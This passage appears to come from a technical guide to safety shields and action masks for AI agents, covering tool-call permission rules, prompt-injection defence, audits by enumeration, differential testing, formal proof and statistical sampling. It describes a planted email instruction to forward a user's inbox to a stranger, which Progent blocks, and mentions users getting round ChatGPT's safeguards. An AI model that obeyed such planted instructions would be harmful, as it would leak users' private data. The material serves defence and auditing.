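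Some schemas already include a value for missing information. The schema in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), a study of hospital discharge notes, has 17 fields with the values "yes", "no" and "not documented". By contrast, *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs the model to fill an unreadable required field with the schema's default or, if the field has a fixed list of values and no default, with the first value in the list. A program that reads the result can't distinguish that value from one the model read in the image.

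### Rules for tool calls

A language model becomes an agent when it can call tools, for instance to send an email or run a program. Enforcing the format of a call does little to make the call correct. In Verma's tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote every call in a valid format even without enforcement, but only about 55% of their calls were correct. Enforcing the format changed neither rate. To prevent harm, a filter also has to check what the call would do.

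*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, when an agent is about to send money (the trigger), a rule can check whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, ask the user for confirmation (the enforcement). Other enforcements stop the agent, run a different action or have the model reconsider. A set of these rules is a post-shield whose designer chooses a fallback for each rule.

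In one test, a simulated household robot received dangerous instructions in ten categories, such as fire and electric shock. It carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category without rules, and none with hand-written rules. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in every 13 safe tasks it could otherwise do. The zero rate applies to kinds of hazard for which somebody had written a rule, and doesn't show how the robot would handle others.

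Vague requirements led to cruder rules. Given the guideline that the robot should not pour liquids where the result would be unsafe, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules that banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant. The hand-written rule allows pouring only onto things on a list of what may get wet. Lists of forbidden commands can instead block too little, and in practice they have proved incomplete.

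### Why the tool's name is not enough

The houseplant rule has to depend on more than the current command. One of the robot's plans is to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. The last command is just "pour", and only the earlier steps show that the mug is full and the laptop is underneath. The state s in m(s,a) must therefore include what the agent has done so far.

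With office tools, whether a call should be allowed also depends on its arguments and the user's request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, point out that sending an email is right if the user asked the agent to update Alice. If the user asked only for a summary of unread messages, the same tool could leak the inbox. An attacker may have planted instructions in one of those messages, a technique called prompt injection. A mask that covers the whole email tool would cause a false block in the first case if it forbids the tool, or a false allow in the second if it permits it.

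Progent's rules therefore cover both the tool's name and its arguments, and the filter blocks any call that no rule allows. In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. The permissions change as the agent works:

1. At first, the agent may only search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on the chat service Slack, so the agent needs permission to read emails and post messages.
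3. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, it may post only to that name.
4. One of the emails it reads contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows this, so the filter blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent goes on with the summary.

A language model writes these rules and proposes changes to them, so a planted instruction could mislead it too. A separate program, a logical solver, therefore checks whether each change would permit any call that was previously blocked. The system automatically applies changes that only remove permissions. Other changes need approval, either from a person or from a fixed setting. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks, only 6% of changes needed approval.

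| Benchmark | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDojo, with a simpler defence that removed whole tools in advance, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded, which is expected if the tool calls' arguments matter.

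Progent's proof guarantees that the set of permitted calls never grows without approval. But in the tests above, the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore resulted mainly from the language model's choice of rules rather than from the proof. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion.

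As with any shield, the guarantee depends on the quality of the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that such rules are easy to get wrong when written by hand, and that a filter on tool calls does not stop attacks that only change what the agent tells the user.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Shi and colleagues think even a person could not tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Hand-written rules that included this knowledge reduced successful attacks to zero, but a company that installs a new tool from an outside supplier may not know whether to trust it.

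## Verifying and auditing a mask

No single test finds every error in a mask, so an audit combines several checks. Comparing the code with its specification misses any danger the specification leaves out, and watching the system run can't show that an action the mask always blocks would have been useful. The audit starts with a written specification of what the mask should do, so that later checks have something to compare the mask with.

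### Write down the rules before reading the code

The record should contain these items:

- the requirement, in words that the people who do the work can dispute
- the assumptions about the environment, including anything the model treats as impossible
- the state map, with the source, rounding and maximum age of each reading
- the risk threshold and the number of steps it covers, if the mask uses them
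- the fallback

As Pranger and Könighofer explain, TempestPy users already have to supply most of these, but largely as code. An auditor who works out the expected answers from that code will repeat any mistakes in it, because code shows what a mask does, not what its designer wanted.

The *Tutorial* on action masking for PettingZoo, a software library for environments with several agents, provides a small example. A prisoner and a guard move one cell at a time on a 7 × 7 grid, with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 6. The prisoner starts at (0,0) and wins by reaching an escape cell, whose column and row are each between 2 and 5. The guard starts at (6,6) and wins by catching the prisoner. The mask should keep the guard on the grid and, according to a comment in the code, off the escape cell.

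Writing down the state map already reveals a mistake. The program numbers each cell as column + 7 × row, which gives values from 0 to 48. It declares only the values 0 to 47, so the guard's starting cell, number 48, is outside the declared range.

No program can check whether the requirement itself is right. People who know the work can help the auditor judge this by identifying which rule would have prevented each past accident and which of last week's ordinary actions the rules would have forbidden.

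### Try every action on a small problem

The auditor can check the guard's mask completely:

1. Place the guard in a cell and get the mask from the program.
2. Execute each of the four moves from a copy of that state, ignoring the mask.
3. Record a 0 if the guard is still in the same cell or has landed on the escape cell, and a 1 otherwise.
4. Compare the four recorded values with the mask.

With 16 possible escape cells, 48 other cells for the guard and four moves, there are 3,072 entries to compare. Whichever escape cell the game picks, the totals are the same:

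| | Move meets the requirement | Move breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Mask permits it | 136 | 0 |
| Mask forbids it | 24 | 32 |

The mask allows no bad moves, but it blocks 24 of the 160 good ones, or 15%. It forbids a move to the left whenever the escape cell is in the next column to the left, without checking whether the guard is in the same row. The other three directions have the same fault.

A programmer testing this rule by hand would probably put the guard next to the escape cell, where every entry is correct. The errors are in the rest of the row or column, and they do more damage than you would expect from the 15% figure. Because the rule applies in every row and column, the guard can't cross the escape cell's row or column. If the escape cell is at (3,3), the guard can reach only nine cells, all in its own corner. In all 16 games, it can't catch a prisoner who heads straight for the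 exit. Someone who saw only the results would conclude that the guard had learned badly.

The auditor needed both the simulator and the written requirement for this check, because the simulator lets the guard walk onto the escape cell and only the requirement shows that this move is wrong. The check misses any mistake that the simulator shares with the mask, and any rule that applies only in larger problems.

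### Compare two programs on random inputs

When there are too many states to list, the auditor can write a second, simpler version of the mask from the written rules and run both on millions of random inputs. This is called differential testing. If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong or the rules are unclear.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of this method on Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may do what in a piece of software. Cedar's authorizer permits or denies each request, so it does the same job as a mask. The team wrote a short reference version in Lean, a language that can also check mathematical proofs, and compared it daily with the production code, which was about ten times as long. They also tested general properties, such as whether printing a rule and reading it back leaves it unchanged. These tests found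 21 bugs, and the work on proofs found four more.

Comparing the two authorizers revealed six of the 21 bugs. In one case, the production code accepted a form of internet address that the reference version rejected. In another, the reference version was wrong. In a third, the two versions measured text length differently, and the team dropped the feature because it confused users.

If the program generates random rules, users and requests independently, most rules refer to things that don't exist, and the run mainly tests the error messages. The team therefore generated inputs that were consistent with each other. Even then, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were simply "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

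Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Some appeared only on inputs that the generators almost never produced, and others were in functions the tests didn't cover. The tests will also miss any error that both versions share, which is a good reason to have someone else write the second one.

### Prove what can be proved

Another fault is that the guard's mask can be empty. If the escape cell is at (5,5) and the guard moves left from its corner and then back, the edge of the grid rules out right and up, and the faulty rule forbids left and down. This happens in only one of the 768 combinations of guard and escape cell, so a random test could easily miss it.

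A model checker finds such states by working through every state that permitted actions can reach in a model. It either confirms that a property holds in all of them or, typically, gives a path to a state where the property fails. A theorem prover checks a chain of logical steps that a person or another program has written, and it can cover infinitely many states at once. The repaired rule for the guard forbids a move only if it leaves the grid or ends on the escape cell. Every cell has at least two neighbours and at most one of them is the escape cell, so at least one move is always permitted. This proof holds for every grid with at least two rows and two columns, whereas the enumeration covered only one size.

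*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a formal check can find failures that testing misses. The robot in the study used laser distance sensors to avoid obstacles. One set of rules forbade moves that could cause a collision. Another forbade repeating nearly the same action in nearly the same place, to stop the robot going round in loops. Together, these rules could leave it with no permitted action. When the loop rules covered the last 100 steps and sorted actions into only three groups, this happened in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 groups it never happened in testing, but a formal check showed that it still could. A likely reason is that 100 steps are enough to use up all 30 groups in one place.

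Kim and colleagues ran their other tests with a setting that had passed the formal check. When they cut off an agent's own access to the distance sensors, it collided in 78% of runs without the shield and in about 1% with the full shield. They attribute the remaining collisions to the limited number of laser beams. The proof showed that the robot would always have an action that satisfied the rules given its readings, but those readings did not include obstacles between beams.

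### A proof about half a trillion cases

The largest comparison of this kind comes from aviation. ACAS X helps pilots avoid collisions by advising them to climb, descend or hold back. It doesn't block any actions, but its advice comes from a table computed from a Markov decision process, much as a shield is. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) first proves a formula for when following a given piece of advice avoids a near-collision, then compares the formula with the table at all 648,591,384,375 grid points.

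If pilots took three seconds to react, then at 97.7% of the points either the table's advice was provably safe or no better advice existed. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, different advice would have been provably safe. In one example, two aircraft would have passed each other safely, but the advice "do not climb" put them on course for a near-collision about 20 seconds later. An error in how the table estimated timing caused this, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

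Many of the 15 billion points may not be real faults. The proof assumes that the pilot follows the first advice forever, while ACAS X would often correct itself. The comparison also covers only the grid points, and between them the system can give advice that differs from the advice at every surrounding point.

The model assumed perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the straight-line assumption and proves which regions are safe even if the other pilot manoeuvres unhelpfully. The proof still assumes a limit on the other aircraft's acceleration, because nobody can guarantee escape from a much more agile aircraft. Each new proof covers more situations, but only those its model includes.

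Software proofs have similar limits. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reported an attack on a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. In 105 million test runs, an AI agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it found a serious one in the Lean software that runs the program, and a crash in archive-reading code that no proof covered.

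The proof checker can have faults too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a fix for an error that would have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. The error did not affect the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs. For a mask, the state map and the code that applies the mask are more likely to have faults than the proof checker, so the auditor should list which parts each proof covers and test the rest.

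### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to powerful AI systems in general. Such systems would have three parts: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. A shield has the same structure on a small scale.

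They argue from the limits of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also assume that the system will later face similar inputs, which may be untrue if an AI can recognise a test or if its use changes the world. They draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s, before better theory brought the rate below 0.4%.

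*Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people can rely on proofs about such complicated systems even if they can't understand or write them. A powerful AI can find the proof, and people need to understand only the specification and a verifier that may be a few hundred lines long. The compression program supports this argument, since ten AI agents built it and proved its main function correct.

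The world model is harder to obtain. Sceptics can accept the logic and still doubt that anyone can describe all the ways an AI's actions might hurt people. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, but suggest that the model need not be exact if it errs on the side of including too much. This protects against false allows, but a model that includes almost everything makes almost every action look dangerous. The absolute shield had this problem on a small grid, where it permitted only 2% of an agent's choices.

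In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and noted that they "remain challenging to construct". The situation was similar for shields in 2026, when Pranger and Könighofer's software automated the calculation but, they said, the remaining requirement was a model of the environment.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but a proof can't show that the model it relies on is accurate, so the disagreement is about how much of the world a task involves. Engineers can write a good model of a water tank or a train's brakes. For an assistant that exchanges emails with strangers, a proof can cover narrow rules, such as who may receive a file, but nobody has a model that predicts what the strangers will do with the file.

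### Sample for false allows

Where proofs stop, the auditor can take a sample of actions that the mask permitted and check whether any was invalid or unsafe. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

So if the auditor finds no failures, the rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Small rates still add up over many decisions:

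| Samples without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a failure in 1,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

The samples must be independent, and consecutive decisions usually aren't. A hundred episodes of 300 steps contain 30,000 decisions, but if one unusual layout causes all the failures, the auditor has tested only 100 layouts. Counting episodes is safer. The 500 episodes in which Kim and colleagues' robot never got stuck are compatible with it getting stuck in 0.6% of episodes, or one in 167.

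The samples should come from the trained policy, which may exploit a false allow that a random policy seldom uses. After the agent is retrained or the mask is repaired, the old samples no longer represent what the agent does, so the auditor needs fresh ones. After a repair, repeating only the case that failed is not enough.

Rare states need their own samples. Suppose ice on the rotors affects one decision in 10,000, and the mask is wrong in half of those cases. A random sample of 30,000 decisions has a 22% chance of containing no error. If the auditor sets up ten independent cases with ice in the simulator, the chance of missing the problem is 0.1%. But the auditor has to think of ice first. Past accidents and the written assumptions are good places to look for such conditions.

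If a mask is designed to allow some risk, one crash doesn't prove an error. Suppose it allows actions with up to a 5% chance of a crash. The auditor can repeat the action 1,000 times from the same state, each time continuing as safely as possible. About 50 crashes would be consistent with the threshold, while 100 would show that the mask should have blocked the action.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety under new conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. By the formula above, its failure rate could still be as high as three per million miles. If other drivers later learn that such cars always give way and start to cut in front of them, that limit no longer applies.

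Sampling alone can't establish very low failure rates without an impractical number of samples. If two filters each fail once in 10,000 decisions and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same decision about once in 100 million. But if both read the same distance sensor, one fault in that sensor can make both fail.

### Look for false blocks

To find false blocks, the auditor needs a simulator. A relaxation test switches off one rule, leaves the others on and compares the results:

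| Return without the rule | Harm without the rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Unchanged | The rule had false blocks |
| Higher | Higher | The rule prevents harm but has a cost |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The rule is unnecessary, or another rule blocks the same actions |
| Lower | Unchanged | The rule helps the agent learn |

The agent has to keep training after the change, since it has never learned to use the newly permitted actions. In the experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, return dropped when the software first updated the shield and recovered as the policy adapted. Stopping a test during the drop would have led to the wrong conclusion. Because results also vary between training runs, the auditor should compare several runs with the rule to several without it.

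A result in the second row needs a finer test. In the grid game, switching off the whole escape-cell rule lets the guard chase the prisoner again, but also lets it stand on the escape cell. Switching the rule off only where the guard is not next to the escape cell removes the 24 false blocks and keeps the four correct ones.

Testing one rule at a time misses overlapping rules. If a wind rule and a distance rule both close the same safe street, removing only one leaves it closed. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and testing them all may be practical in a fast simulator. For larger sets, auditors can use the log to pick out rules that often block the same action.

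The auditor should also look at how episodes end, because the success rate alone doesn't show why runs fail. One of Kim and colleagues' well-trained agents succeeded in 87% of runs both without a shield and with the collision rules. The same rules eliminated collisions for the agent without sensor access, but it reached the goal in only 40% of runs and ran out of time in the rest, often moving back and forth. Adding the rule against loops raised its success rate to 47%, and choosing the permitted action closest to the agent's own choice raised it to 69%. The last improvement didn't change any rule, so the shield's choice of replacement actions had caused some of the failures.

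Another test uses behaviour already known to be safe, which an absolute shield should never block. The auditor can replay a skilled pilot's flights and examine every action the mask would have blocked. A block doesn't prove that the mask is wrong, because the pilot may have taken a risk and been lucky. A mask with a risk threshold will inevitably block some safe behaviour, as the example with two branches showed.

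Experts can judge actions that no simulator represents well. They should see a mixture of blocked and permitted actions without being told which are which, because people who know that a system blocked something tend to look for a reason. Half of the blocked actions could be chosen at random, and the other half could be those the policy ranked highest before masking. In the grid game, 24 of the 56 zeros for each escape cell are wrong, so a random sample of ten would almost certainly include a wrong one. For learned masks, the sample should also include states in which a rarely valid action is valid. If two experts disagree about an action, the written requirement may be unclear.

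### Log every block and fallback

For each decision, the system should store the raw observation, the state it was mapped to, the full mask and the policy's scores before masking. It should also store the action the agent chose, the action it carried out, any rule that blocked an action, and the versions of the model, mask and policy.

Some events justify a new audit even if they happen only once:

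- The mask is empty although a proof ruled this out.
- The environment does something that the model treats as impossible. Fulton and Platzer use software that derives a check for this from the model itself.
- Harm follows an action that the mask permitted as completely safe.
- The agent carries out an action that the mask forbade, which usually means a coding error.

Other warning signs appear only over time. If the mask normally blocks 2% of decisions, it should block about 20 in every 1,000. If the decisions were independent, 40 or more blocks would be very unlikely by chance. The cause could be a new policy, a failing sensor or a change in the surroundings. A sudden fall to zero is just as suspicious, since someone may have disconnected the mask. Repeated blocks in one place suggest the agent is stuck. Frequent fallbacks are a problem even when each one is safe, because the designer probably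 expected them to be rare.

A planned change can also invalidate the last audit. New sensors require new tests of the state map, and a new policy requires new samples. Each confirmed error should become a permanent test that runs after every change. Disselkoen and colleagues saved inputs from their random tests, and these later exposed mistakes in new features before release.

| Error | Symptom | Check |
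|---|---|---|
| The requirement leaves out a danger | Harm although the agent followed every rule | Review past accidents with people who know the work |
| A rule is too broad | The agent never enters some areas, or return rises without the rule | Enumeration, relaxation test, expert review |
| The code differs from the written rule | Two versions of the mask disagree | Differential testing or proof |
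| Permitted actions lead to a dead end | Empty mask | Model checker, or a random policy restricted to permitted actions |
| The model is wrong | "Impossible" events, or more harm than calculated | Compare logged outcomes with the model |
| The state map picks the wrong state | The mask would be right for a different situation | Feed in frozen, false, late and missing readings |
| A learned mask misses a rare action | The agent never takes that action | Measure errors for each action, in states where it is valid |
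| The policy exploits a false allow | Harm and reward rise together | Sample from the trained policy |
| The fallback is unsafe | Harm soon after a fallback | Test the fallback in every state that can trigger it |
| The program doesn't apply the mask | Forbidden actions reach the environment | Check executed actions with a separate program |
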